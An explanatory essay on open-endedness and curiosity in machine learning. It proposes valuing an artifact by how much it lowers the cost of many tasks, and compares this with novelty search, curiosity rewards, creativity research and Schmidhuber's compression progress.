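# Open-endedness and curiosity as the making of new things that are useful for many tasks

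## What do open-endedness and curiosity mean in machine learning?

Open-endedness is the property of a system that keeps producing new and interesting things with no fixed end point. The most common example is biological evolution, followed by human technology. Curiosity, which machine-learning researchers also call intrinsic motivation, is a drive to explore or learn that does not depend on a reward from a preset task. Both open-ended and curious systems need a rule for choosing what to make or try next. Choosing whatever is new works poorly, because new things are easy to make and most of them are useless. One proposed answer is that a thing is interesting when it is new and can be reused for many different tasks.

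A carpenter's workshop can illustrate the main terms. An *artifact* is anything the carpenter makes and can keep, such as a chair, a drawing, a jig (a guide that holds a board at a set angle to the saw), or even the skill of cutting a dovetail joint. For a computer system, the artifacts are more likely to be programs, proofs or learned skills. A *task* is a goal together with a way of measuring how well someone reached it, or how much time or other resources they used, such as building a stable table in under six hours. The *environment* is the surroundings in which the work happens, including benches and tools left from earlier work. The *library* is the store of artifacts the carpenter keeps for later use, such as the jigs and drawings on the wall. The carpenter may sell a chair but keep the jig used to make its legs, and later use that jig to cut picture frames.

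### Fixed objectives and systems that keep going

Most machine learning starts from one task. An engineer chooses a score, such as the share of photographs a program labels correctly, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers in small steps that tend to raise the score. Training ends when the score stops rising or is good enough. The engineer then has a solution to that task, and the procedure doesn't require finding another.

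Evolution has no such stopping point. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, compare life on Earth to a single run of one algorithm, which has lasted billions of years and produced photosynthesis, the flight of birds and human intelligence. They use the giraffe to show how the process keeps going. Trees were once just one more way for an organism to survive and reproduce, but once they existed, a tall animal could live by eating their leaves. Technology shows a similar pattern. Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, describe an analysis of patents in which new clusters of industries kept appearing.

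Selecting for a fixed objective can also make that objective harder to reach. Suppose a simulated evolution breeds robots for walking speed, and one robot has the beginnings of a wing. The wing does not make it faster, so the program discards the robot and loses any descendants it might have had. An artifact like that, whose main value is that it leads to later ones, is a *stepping stone*. Lehman and Stanley's novelty search, an algorithm that drops the objective altogether, is more likely to keep stepping stones. It compares each robot's gait with earlier gaits and breeds from the robots that differ enough. Starting from simulated two-legged robots that could not walk, novelty search produced robots that walked significantly better, on average, than robots conventionally bred to walk well.

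Stanley and colleagues concede, however, that such programs stop producing anything interesting within days, because there are only so many ways to walk. After that, the programs produce an almost endless supply of jittery gaits, each different from the last. DeepMind's AdA, a far larger system, met a similar limit. AdA is an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion task variants. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the novelty of what AdA could do began to level off after about a month of training, and attributes this to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network.

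### Where the term came from

In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023), Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues trace the use of "open-ended" for intelligent machines to a 1969 text by Reader, the earliest they could find. Reader argued that people can master an unlimited range of tasks, so comparing a machine with them task by task would never finish and could never prove the machine intelligent. To keep up the pretense of a human intellect, the machine would have to keep learning too.

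The term "open-endedness" took hold in artificial life, the field that studies lifelike processes by building them in software, hardware or living material. Researchers there wanted to know why evolution in their simulations settled on a fixed point or cycled, while evolution in nature kept producing new forms. Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *On Creativity and Open-Endedness*, point to early uses of the phrase "open-ended evolution" by Lindgren in 1991 and Ray in 1996. Thomas Ray had also built Tierra, one of several artificial worlds, including Avida and Geb, whose makers hoped to see complexity explode. In 1992 Mark Bedau introduced statistics for measuring how open-ended such a world is, and Geb eventually passed the most demanding version of the test. The result was disappointing because, according to Stanley and colleagues, observers could see Geb's creatures learn to chase each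 other or grow faster, but little else. This gap between the test result and what people saw started an argument about what the term means.

Researchers still disagree about how to define open-endedness. Among the definitions collected by Soros and colleagues, Taylor's (1999) requires that new forms keep appearing instead of stopping at some optimum, while one by Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues (2008) requires that complexity be able to increase indefinitely. In the same period, researchers began to treat open-endedness as separate from evolution because, as Packard and colleagues explain, a process can keep creating new things without being biological, or even Darwinian.

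Sigaud and colleagues count more than 200 machine-learning papers that used the term "open-ended learning" in 2022, but very few attempts to define it. Some researchers want the environment to be open-ended. For example, the POET algorithm keeps generating harder environments while improving the agents that must cope with them. Others follow Weng's work on developmental robots from around 2000 and want the agent to be open-ended, so that it keeps learning skills for tasks its programmers did not know about. In June 2026, Zhu and Van Roy wrote in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* that the field still had no coherent definition.

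Current work on AI agents also calls individual tasks open-ended. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), by Shi, Ji and colleagues, uses the term for research tasks, such as improving a method whose optimum nobody knows. An agent can work on such a task for an afternoon and stop. The older sense is much more demanding because it requires a process that keeps producing new artifacts.

### Curiosity as a reward

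In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the *agent* learns by acting and receiving rewards. Extrinsic rewards come from the task, like points in a video game, while the agent calculates intrinsic rewards itself. Curiosity is the best-known kind of intrinsic reward. The idea came from psychology, where intrinsic motivation means doing something because it is enjoyable in itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber worked out such mechanisms for learning machines at the start of the 1990s, but other researchers at first overlooked them. Barto and colleagues helped revive the subject in 2004. Sigaud and colleagues quote their practical aim, which was for an agent to spend a long developmental period gathering reusable skills for a wide range of later challenges.

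The commonest recipe rewards surprise. In the version that Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested, the agent sees an image x, takes an action a, and sees the next image x′. One neural network, φ, condenses each image into a list of numbers. A second network, f, predicts the list for the next image from the current image and the action. The reward is the squared distance between prediction and outcome:

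r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

The second network keeps training as the agent explores. In a corridor that the agent has walked a hundred times, the network's error is close to zero, and so is the reward. The agent therefore gets more reward in unfamiliar places.

Burda and colleagues trained agents on this reward alone, without rewarding them for game points, in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. With one method of condensing the images, the curious agents scored more points than a randomly acting agent in 75 percent of the Atari games. A curious agent in Super Mario Bros. reached 11 different levels. The game Breakout, in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, shows why this can work. As more bricks disappear, the remaining pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict, whereas losing brings back the same intact wall, which is easier to predict. Burda and colleagues are cautious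 about the results because people designed these games, and a good designer puts new sights where the points are. In some games, seeking new sights did not lead to points, and a curious agent could score lower than a random one.

Curiosity is most useful when the outside reward is rare. In a maze of nine rooms with a single reward in the farthest room, agents trained on that reward alone never found it, while agents with curiosity added typically learned to reach it every time.

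### The noisy television

Then Burda and colleagues put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though in long enough runs the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the thought experiment in its simplest form, where the agent stops in front of the screen and makes no further progress.

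A screen of 100 by 100 pixels, each randomly black (0) or white (1), can show 2^10,000 different pictures. In practice no picture ever appears twice, so the screen scores highest in the maze on a simple count of new sights. The best possible prediction for each pixel is one-half, which is always off by one-half. The squared error is therefore 0.25 per pixel and 2,500 per picture, and training can't reduce it. Every wall and doorway in the maze eventually becomes predictable, but an agent rewarded for prediction error keeps getting 2,500 for each picture on the screen.

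*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the method of rewarding prediction error and its problem with noise to Schmidhuber's work of 1991. That work also introduced the first remedy, which was to reward decreases in error instead of error itself. In principle, noise then brings no reward, but in practice an agent has to estimate the decrease from noisy samples. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compared several curiosity rewards in a world where some cells were random. Rewarding raw error failed completely. Rewarding the drop in error after each training step did better, but its final average error was 2.94, against 2.35 for an agent that moved at random, because chance fluctuations on the noisy cells looked like learning. Other remedies also have gaps. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) points out that an agent that ignores a screen flipping among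 a few familiar pictures could still sit forever in front of one that shows an infinite series of new ones.

### Ten thousand bowls of oatmeal

Novelty alone is not enough even when the output isn't random noise, as game developers have found. Many games use procedural generation, in which a program makes landscapes, creatures or weapons according to rules, and their marketing usually emphasizes the huge number of different things the program can make. Kate Compton, a developer and AI researcher who worked on the game Spore, compared this to pouring 10,000 bowls of plain oatmeal. It is easy to make each bowl unique, because every oat can be in a different position, but as Rabii and Cook (2023) summarize her point in *Why Oatmeal is Cheap*, that does not make the bowls interesting or valuable.

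The marketing for Borderlands 3 promised over one billion guns. No Man's Sky offered 1.8 × 10^19 planets, and players complained that the planets were repetitive. *Cognitively-Grounded Procedural Content Generation* (Cardona-Rivera, 2017) compares the experience to looking into a kaleidoscope, where no two frames are the same, but after a few the viewer has grasped the range of what can appear and is no longer surprised.

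Rabii and Cook also proved a result that helps to explain why large numbers come so cheap. Let N be the number of different outputs a generator can make, |G| the length of its code in bits, and K* the length of the shortest program that could reproduce its most complex output. Then, for a generator that always finishes and turns each different input into a different output,

log₂ N ≤ K* ≤ |G| + log₂ N

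No Man's Sky has about 2^64 planets. If each planet comes from its own input number, 64 binary digits are enough to pick out any one of them, and everything else about that planet comes from code that all the planets share. Doubling the number of planets takes one more digit and no new ideas from the designers. Variety that a player would notice generally has to come from |G|, the knowledge that the designers put into the code, which takes a lot of work to add. Even a long program doesn't guarantee that kind of variety, because the theorem is about complexity, and a screen of noise is as complex as its size allows.

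In a talk that Cross (2017) reported in *Practical procedural generation (for everyone!)*, Compton recommended making fewer items, but ones that players can tell apart, and saw no harm in repeating the trees. Artificial life has the same problem. Packard and colleagues discuss a very simple model by Hintze that endlessly generates new entities, all statistically much the same. They take this as proof that a definition of open-endedness needs the word "interesting", though they admit the word is vague and subjective.

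A filter that rejects whatever an agent can't learn will remove noise but not oatmeal, because an agent can learn everything there is to learn about a new bowl. *OMNI* (2023), a paper on choosing tasks for open-ended agents, found that countless learnable but uninteresting tasks usually remain after such a filter, many of them minor variations on tasks the agent has already learned. Zhu and Van Roy make a related objection, that an agent may keep producing new and learnable behavior without acquiring any information that improves its performance. The carpenter could likewise cover the wall with jigs for 41 degrees, 41.1 degrees and 41.2 degrees, each of them new and easy to master. An agent therefore also needs a way to judge which new things are worth making.

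## What exactly does the definition say?

An artifact is interesting to a system when adding it to the system's library lets the system do many different tasks with fewer resources, and the savings exceed the resources needed to make and keep the artifact. Curiosity is then the drive to make such artifacts, and an open-ended system is one that keeps making them. The definition can be made precise in different ways, depending on what "many" and "fewer resources" mean. The formula below is one way, and it makes these choices easier to see.

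### Value as cost saved

Let L be the library, a a new artifact, and t one of the tasks that may come up. Write c(t | L) for the lowest cost at which the system can do task t with the library it has, and c(t | L + a) for the lowest cost once the library also holds a. Each task has a weight w(t), which stands for how likely or how important it is, and k(a) is the cost of making and keeping the artifact. The value of a is then

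V(a) = Σₜ w(t) × [c(t | L) − c(t | L + a)] − k(a)

The part in square brackets is the saving on one task. Cost can mean hours, money, computing time or errors, as long as every term uses the same unit. Some tasks are impossible without the right tool, which would make their cost infinite and let a single task dominate the sum. Capping the cost, for example at the price of hiring someone else to do the job, avoids this.

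Suppose a carpenter expects five kinds of task, each taking 10 hours. Four of them are high up, such as painting a ceiling and repairing a gutter. The fifth is mounting a heavy cabinet on a sloping wall. A ladder saves 3 hours on each of the first four tasks, and a custom bracket saves 8 hours on the fifth. Leaving aside the cost of making them, they compare as follows:

| Artifact | Saving on each of tasks 1–4 | Saving on task 5 | Value with equal weights (0.2 each) | Value with weight 0.6 on task 5 and 0.1 on each other |
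| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ladder | 3 hours | 0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Bracket | 0 | 8 hours | 1.6 | 4.8 |

With equal weights, the ladder scores 0.2 × (3 + 3 + 3 + 3) = 2.4 and the bracket scores 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. If cabinets on sloping walls make up 60% of the work, the bracket is worth four times as much as the ladder. The two score the same when that task has a weight of 3/11, or about 0.27. This is not far above 0.2, so a fairly small error in the weights can change which artifact looks better.

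Because the weights add up to one, these values are average hours saved per task. A ladder that takes 6 hours to build therefore saves that much time after two and a half tasks, on average. To compare savings with k(a) directly, the carpenter can instead set each weight to the number of times the task will come up.

### Why a duplicate is worth nothing

Suppose the carpenter already owns a ladder and never needs two at once. A second, identical ladder saves nothing on any task, so it scores zero before its own cost is subtracted and slightly less than zero after. If two people had to work high up at the same time, the second ladder would have some value, because it would save hours by doing something the first could not.

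This means the formula needs no separate term for novelty to the system itself. An artifact has positive value only if it does something the library could not already do with as little effort. If the library already has a jig for 41 degrees, adding one for 41.1 degrees saves at most the moment it takes to adjust the old one. A new picture of static on a television makes no task easier. The formula therefore gives almost no value to either bowls of oatmeal or noise.

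A carpenter who has never seen a ladder and invents one gets the full 2.4, even though people have built ladders for thousands of years. *Creativity and artificial intelligence*, a 1998 paper by the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, distinguishes between ideas that are new only to the person who has them and ideas that are new in all of history. The formula can measure either kind of novelty, depending on what L contains. If L holds everything humanity has made, the reinvented ladder is a duplicate and scores zero. A learning system's own library is usually the more practical choice, because an agent that can't open doors gains a lot by learning how, no matter how many others already can. If it can copy the skill, though, that may take less effort than inventing it again.

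The value of an artifact also depends on the order in which artifacts are made. A scaffold that would save the same hours as the ladder is worth much less once the ladder exists. Other artifacts are useful only together. A drill and a bit save nothing separately, so a carpenter who scores one object at a time would never make either. Stepping stones raise the same difficulty. One way to fix this is to add the making of later artifacts to the list of tasks, so that a jig gets credit for speeding up the building of ladders. But that works only for later artifacts that somebody has already thought of, which excludes the stepping stones that matter most in evolution.

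### Total saving and breadth

Under equal weights, the ladder beat the bracket because it saved 12 hours in total against 8. The number of tasks it helped with had no separate effect. With five equally weighted tasks, an artifact that saves 10 hours on one task scores 2, while an artifact that saves 1 hour on each scores 1. The first scores higher even though it helps with only one task. The formula measures expected usefulness, so if "many different tasks" is to mean anything more than that, breadth has to be added to the formula separately.

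The simplest measure is the number of tasks an artifact helps with, which is 1 for the first artifact and 5 for the second. But an artifact that saved only a second on each of five tasks would also score 5, so the count needs to exclude tasks where the saving is below some minimum.

Another way is to give less credit for each further hour saved on the same task, for example by taking the square root of each saving before adding. This favors breadth, since saving ten hours on one task earns about 3.2 points, while saving one hour on each of five tasks earns 5. With equal weights, the ladder's lead over the bracket grows proportionally, from 2.4 against 1.6 to about 1.4 against 0.6. The weights can still decide the result. If the fifth task has a weight of 0.6, the bracket still wins, by about 1.7 to 0.7.

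It is also possible to keep breadth as a second number and not mix it with the first. If s(t) is the saving on task t, then

B(a) = (Σₜ s(t))² / Σₜ s(t)²

is the effective number of tasks helped. It equals 4 for the ladder and 1 for the bracket. An artifact that saves 8 hours on one task and 1 hour on each of four others helps with five tasks, but its effective number is only about 2.1, because most of the saving comes from one place.

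The better argument for rewarding breadth is that the list of tasks is never complete. Something that has helped with five very different jobs will probably help with a sixth that nobody listed, whereas a bracket shaped for one wall probably won't. Breadth is therefore evidence about the missing tasks, and stronger evidence when the known tasks are less alike. A carpenter who knew every task and its weight, and cared only about hours saved, would have no reason to reward breadth, because doing so would sometimes mean choosing to save 5 hours in total instead of 10.

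Any measure of breadth depends on a prior judgment about which tasks are distinct, and the definition doesn't supply one. If someone split the fifth task into ten, one for each color of cabinet, the bracket would help with ten tasks. The plain count and the effective number would both rise, but the weighted sum would stay the same as long as the old task's weight was divided among the ten new ones.

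### Poincaré's criterion

The mathematician Henri Poincaré gave an early version of the idea in *Science and Method* (1908), where he wrote that "the most interesting facts are those which may serve many times". He was answering Tolstoy, who thought "science for its own sake" absurd because nobody can know all facts, so people should choose the ones that serve their practical and above all their moral needs. Poincaré agreed that scientists have to choose, since while a scientist discovers one fact, billions of billions of others occur in a cubic millimeter of the scientist's body. But he rejected immediate usefulness as the guide. People who worked only for an immediate application, he argued, would leave nothing behind them, and every new need would mean starting again.

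For Poincaré, this depended on the lucky fact that the same things recur in the world. He imagined a world with 60 billion chemical elements instead of about 60, all equally common. Every new pebble would probably consist of some unknown substance, and everything people knew about other pebbles would be useless. In the formula's terms, no artifact would lower the cost of more than one task. Poincaré concluded that scientists should prefer facts that seem simple, because simple things are more likely to recur. He thought biologists were right to find the cell more interesting than the whole animal, because cells from very different organisms resemble each other more than the organisms do.

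He also described an equivalent of the worthless duplicate, which is one more fact that fits a rule already beyond doubt. Such facts lose their interest because they teach nothing new, and the exceptions become important. His example was measuring points to determine a curve. A practical person measures only the points needed for one purpose, which bunch together in a few places and are no use for anything else. A scientist measures the two ends first, then the middle, and so on until they can draw the whole curve, which will serve any purpose.

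Poincaré's criterion differs slightly from the definition. He did not distinguish facts that are useful many times in one task, as a bread knife is every morning, from facts that are useful in many different tasks, although his preference for general laws suggests he meant the latter. He was writing about which facts to look for, and said little about the effort of finding them. He also wrote that scientists study nature because it is beautiful, not because it is useful, but that the longing for beauty happens to lead to the same choices as the longing for the useful.

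### The standard definition of creativity

Psychologists have long defined creativity as combining novelty with usefulness. Their standard definition, which Runco and Jaeger summarized in 2012, requires a creative idea or product to be both original and effective. Other versions use "novel and useful" or "novel and valuable". The usual reason for the second condition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that something can be new but worthless, like a meaningless string of letters. Many readers find the same thought in Kant, who remarked that there can be "original nonsense".

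Turning the two conditions into a score is harder than it looks. Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, explain why adding them fails. An airplane made of cinderblocks would get a high score for originality alone, and a reinvented wheel would get one for usefulness alone. Multiplying solves this, because a zero on either side makes the whole score zero. Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, multiplied three quantities (novelty, usefulness and surprise), each between 0 and 1. But a plain product pushes scores down, so that an idea rated 0.5 for both originality and usefulness gets only 0.25. Kim and Runco propose a weighted geometric mean instead,

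C = U^α × O^β, with α + β = 1

where U is usefulness and O is originality. With equal weights, the idea rated 0.5 on both now scores 0.5, and a zero on either still makes the whole score zero.

The cost-saving formula excludes the same two examples by subtraction, since a cinderblock airplane saves nothing on any journey and a reinvented wheel saves nothing for anyone who already has wheels. This avoids having to measure originality separately, which would require choosing a way to calculate how different two things are. But originality then adds no value of its own. Suppose two ladders each save 3 hours and cost the same, but one has an ordinary design and the other is unlike any seen before. The formula values them equally, while the standard definition ranks the unusual one higher. A defender of the standard definition could argue that the unusual ladder is more likely to be a stepping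 stone to something else.

People also give novelty a weight of its own when they judge creativity. Lloyd-Cox, Pickering and Bhattacharya (2022), in *Evaluating Creativity*, asked 121 people to rate ideas for novelty, usefulness and creativity. Some of the ideas were unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a brick, from a laboratory test, and others were real suggestions for urban planning projects. Novelty contributed more to the creativity ratings in the laboratory test than in the planning projects, while usefulness contributed less. They also describe a 2015 study by Diedrich and colleagues, in which 18 people rated around 5,000 ideas and drawings. Creativity ratings followed novelty far more closely than usefulness, though usefulness mattered more among ideas that were already novel. So a score based only on added usefulness would not match what people mean by "creative" when nothing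 practical is at stake. It seems closer to how they judge ideas that somebody might carry out.

Lloyd-Cox and colleagues also note that ratings of novelty and usefulness are often negatively correlated, which may be why ideas that are both very novel and very useful are hard to find.

The standard definition doesn't require a creative thing to be useful for many tasks. The custom bracket is original and it works, so it can count as creative even if the carpenter uses it once and throws it away. *OMNI* doesn't require interesting tasks to be broadly useful either. It describes them as, for example, worthwhile and novel, and a task can be worthwhile without helping with any other.

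### Who has joined novelty to reuse?

The essayist and investor Paul Graham (2017) describes something close to this definition. He writes that the most valuable insights are "both general and surprising", and gives Newton's law F = ma as an example. Gossip is surprising but not general. Graham thinks that even a tiny amount of novelty is worth having in an idea that applies very widely, because the wide application multiplies its value. The weighted sum is similar, because a saving of a few minutes adds up when it recurs across thousands of tasks. However, Graham is giving advice to people who write and think, and he doesn't say how to measure generality or surprise.

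A commenter on *Are interesting problems useful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that mathematicians tend to find something interesting when it shows up in many contexts, and that showing up in many contexts is also a good sign of usefulness. The example given is groups, abstract structures that describe symmetry, among other things. The commenter discusses breadth but not novelty, which the definition also requires.

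A closer match comes from research on open-ended learning. In *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, Momennejad and Raileanu (2026) start from a set of primitives, which are small reusable operations such as comparing two things or retrieving the most similar example. Rules of composition join primitives into longer procedures by sequencing them, repeating them or choosing between them. Everything a system could build this way is its *closure*. Momennejad and Raileanu consider a new thing interesting when it expands the closure, either as a new primitive that makes new combinations possible or as a new pattern for using old primitives. They measure progress by whether the system develops a smaller, more reusable set of primitives that reaches more varied and deeper combinations across different families of tasks.

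Here, too, a duplicate adds nothing, because it makes nothing new reachable. But a new unit can save effort without making anything new reachable. Momennejad and Raileanu give the example of a three-step pattern (calculate a distance, check it against a threshold, then branch) that appears in 90 percent of navigation tasks. Their system would wrap the pattern up as a single unit for later use. The unit adds nothing to what the system could in principle build, since all three steps were already there, but it saves effort on nearly every navigation task. The cost formula captures that saving directly, and the size of the closure does not. The size of the closure can't separate good libraries from bad ones at all. Zero and the rule "add one" already generate infinitely many numbers, and Momennejad and Raileanu point out that a badly chosen set of primitives produces an infinite closure just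 as easily.

They therefore favor small libraries, to stop a system from collecting brittle fragments that each work in only one place. The term k(a) has a similar effect in the formula, but only if keeping an artifact uses meaningful resources. If storage and search used none, even a fragment that saved one second on one task would be worth keeping. Brevity can also measure reuse, because a piece that appears in many solutions makes the whole collection shorter to write down.

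Neither Poincaré nor any of these later writers gives the formula with its costs and weights.

### Whose tasks, and which weights?

The standard definition of creativity doesn't fully specify who is judging, and the formula has the same problem. Soros and colleagues observe that the meanings of value, novelty and surprise depend on who is evaluating, what they are evaluating and the context. Colin (2017), in *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity*, uses two examples to separate two of these choices. Betty, a New Caledonian crow, made a tool to reach food. She had never made one like it or seen another crow do so, and it worked for her purpose. Van Gogh's reputation rests on comparing his work with the history of art, by the standards of today's critics. Colin concludes that calling something creative makes sense only relative to a context, which determines what is new,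 and a norm, which determines what is effective.

In the formula, the context is the library L. The norm is the list of tasks, together with their weights and the way of measuring cost. Changing any of these can change the answer. The bracket may be worth little to a carpenter who will never see that wall again but a lot to the building's owner. A weight can stand for how often a task comes up or how much it matters. A fire extinguisher helps with one rare task, but it still scores well if the weight reflects how bad a fire would be. Few people would call it broadly useful, which is another reason to keep breadth separate from total value.

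An artifact's usefulness also depends on when it is judged. After the first demonstration of the laser in 1960, many people saw it as an invention in search of an application, and it would have scored poorly on the tasks they had in mind. By the 1970s it was central to optical fiber communication. A system that decides what to make next has to rely on its estimate of V, and that estimate is likely to be least accurate for artifacts whose uses don't exist yet.

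The hardest case is an artifact that changes the tasks. Colin discusses the psychologist Csikszentmihalyi's view that Van Gogh became creative only after his death, when enough experts came to feel that his paintings had something important to contribute. Colin takes this to mean that an artist can change the norms by which people judge the work. Something similar happens in evolution without any judges, as when trees made it worthwhile for an animal to be tall. The sum in the formula runs over a fixed list of tasks, so it includes a tree's usefulness for tasks that already existed but omits the new task of reaching its leaves. Letting the list grow would fix that, but a working system would then need a rule for deciding which new tasks to add.

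## How does it differ from calling things interesting because they are learnable, compressible or liked by people?

The definition based on reuse needs a list of tasks before it can score anything, but its main alternatives don't. Depending on the alternative, a thing is interesting if an observer can learn from it, if it lets a learner describe its experience more briefly, or if people would find it interesting. Under all of these definitions, a powerful proof technique is interesting and noise isn't, but they differ on trivia, tools for a single job, and art.

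### Novel and learnable

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer who watches a system produce one artifact after another and tries to predict the later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing only the first t artifacts, and let E stand for the average over any randomness in the artifacts. The system is open-ended for that observer if it is both novel and learnable:

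Novel: for all t and all T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnable: for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Novelty means that if the observer stopped learning at any point, some later artifact would be harder to predict. Learnability means that seeing more artifacts always helps the observer predict later ones.

One of their examples is a research student who reads another lab's papers in order. With made-up numbers, the student's errors might look like this:

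| | Error on paper 5 | Error on paper 6 | Error on paper 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After reading 2 papers | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| After reading 3 papers | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| After reading 4 papers | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The errors rise from left to right, so the papers are novel, and fall from top to bottom, so they are learnable. A screen of static fails the test because, once the observer knows how often a pixel is white, later pictures are no harder to predict, on average, than earlier ones. Bowls of oatmeal fail for the same reason once the observer has learned how much they vary.

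Whether something counts as open-ended depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs could be both novel and learnable for an engineering student, but a mouse could learn nothing from it, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace might find nothing new in it. It also depends on the observer's memory. Someone who reads Wikipedia articles in a suitable order may find them open-ended for a long time, but a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the article on the chain rule, and from then on having read more articles no longer helps. Hughes and colleagues count the Go program AlphaGo as open-ended for expert players, because it kept finding strategies that surprised them and that they could learn from, though an average player would at some point stop learning from it.

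Hughes and colleagues put interestingness in the observer's choice of what counts as an error, not in either condition. A student who reads papers for their methods doesn't care about failing to predict the font, so the font isn't interesting to that student. The researchers thought earlier definitions had treated interestingness too vaguely or too narrowly, and they wanted one that would work for any observer and for systems as different as biological evolution and superhuman AI. But the observer must fix the measure of error before knowing anything about the system. Otherwise it could ignore the system's artifacts, invent novel and learnable ones of its own, and call the system open-ended because of them.

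The measure of error therefore has much the same role as the task list in the reuse definition, because for both, someone has to decide beforehand what matters. If an observer counted only errors about features that affect a given list of tasks, the two definitions would be closer, but predicting a ladder would still be different from saving time by using it. Hughes and colleagues recognize the problem. They write that in a domain as broad as all of mathematics, an open-ended system might end up pursuing obscure theorems, and researchers will need ways to direct it toward interesting and useful ones.

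### Compression progress

Hughes and colleagues also give a version of their definition that replaces the error in predicting an artifact with the number of bits needed to encode it. They conjecture that the two versions are equivalent under suitable conditions. The link between learning and compression is much older, and Jürgen Schmidhuber had already built a theory of curiosity on it.

In the theory that Schmidhuber set out in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, an agent keeps a history h of everything it has seen and done, and a model p that compresses the history. C(p, h) is the number of bits needed to write down the model and to correct its wrong predictions. When the agent learns something, its old model gives way to a better one, and its reward is

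r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

Suppose the agent's record of the weather takes 10,000 bits. The agent finds a rule that takes 200 bits to write down and leaves 6,000 bits of details it doesn't predict. The reward is 10,000 − 6,200 = 3,800 bits. The agent gets this reward only once, since the rule is then part of its old model. Static brings no reward, because no rule makes it shorter.

Schmidhuber illustrates this with a room of red and blue boxes. Each red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box contains noise. The agent makes progress only after opening red boxes, so it learns to look for the next red one. He applies the same idea to music. A melody is boring if the listener has just heard it twenty times, or if its rhythm and tonality are completely unfamiliar. Interesting melodies are in between, and the listener can quickly find a new regularity in them. The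 punch line of a joke breaks the expected pattern, and then the listener sees how it fits after all, which saves a few bits.

Compression progress is a special case of the cost-saving formula in which each task is to describe one past observation, cost is measured in bits, every task has a weight of one, and k(a) is the length of the new rule. The weather rule then saves 4,000 bits and is 200 bits long, so its value is again 3,800. Applying one rule to many observations is a kind of reuse, and it raises the rule's value.

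Usefulness depends on tasks, but an agent that wants to compress its history has to describe everything it has seen, whether or not any task depends on it. A carpenter who worked out how sawdust settles on the workshop floor could describe the floor more briefly every day without doing any job faster. Conversely, a carpenter who already understands ladders learns nothing by building one and so makes no compression progress, but the ladder still saves three hours on every job high up.

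*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) raises two objections to the theory as an account of human interest. The first, which Looks credits to Rayhawk, is that some things that would be interesting by this definition don't interest people. The output of a random number generator may be an example. A few lines of code can produce millions of digits that look random, and a learner that discovered the code could greatly shorten its record of them, but hardly anyone would care about the digits. The second objection concerns hyperbolic discounting, the human tendency to put too much weight on rewards that are close in time. Looks argues that this tendency also makes people prefer rewards in a form that keeps them from having enough too soon, and that this preference often overrides the one for compression progress. If so, what people choose to look at is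 poor evidence of how much they are learning from it.

In 2026, Finzi and colleagues proposed a related measure, *epiplexity*. Momennejad and Raileanu say it measures the information that an observer with limited resources can extract from data, and that it separates learnable structure from unpredictable noise. Like compression progress, it doesn't depend on what anyone will do with the structure.

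### Can past progress predict future progress?

An agent can find out how much compression progress something offers only by learning it, but it needs an estimate beforehand to choose what to study next. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) therefore defines a thing as interesting if past experience suggests that it will yield more compression progress.

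An agent could try to learn such forecasts from examples, but the paper describes three difficulties. Something instructive becomes boring as the agent learns, so the correct forecast keeps changing. Each example may take a whole training run to produce, because that is how long it can take to find out how much progress something brings. And when a model trains on many examples at once, it is hard to tell which of them made it better.

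They turned instead to a mathematical question, which treats an object as a string of bits and learning as a search for ever shorter programs that produce the string. Given more time, the search sometimes finds a shorter program. If it has reached level t and last made progress at level m, how likely is it to make progress again?

The answer depends on where the objects come from, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three assumptions about this, called *priors*. The length prior assumes that the string is typed at random. The algorithmic prior assumes that a program is typed at random and the string is its output, so strings with short programs are more common. The speed prior also favors short programs, but makes strings rarer if their programs take a long time to run.

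Under both the length prior and the algorithmic prior, the probability of further progress is roughly

2^−(t − m)

apart from a correction that depends on the length of the string. Each further level without progress cuts the chance by about half, and ten levels cut it by a factor of about 1,000. The algorithmic prior is more optimistic, however. If k is the length of the best description so far, further progress is about k − t − 1 times as likely as under the length prior, and the expected saving is about (k − t − 1)(k − t)/4 times as large. When k − t is 21, those factors are 20 and 105. Under the speed prior, both the chance of further progress and the expected saving are close to zero, because a better description would probably have turned up already.

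So the advice to stay with whatever has recently produced something is sound under two of the assumptions and nearly useless under the third. Level t stands for the longest time that any program of t bits can run before it stops. This time grows faster than any computable function, so no physical computer could carry out the search.

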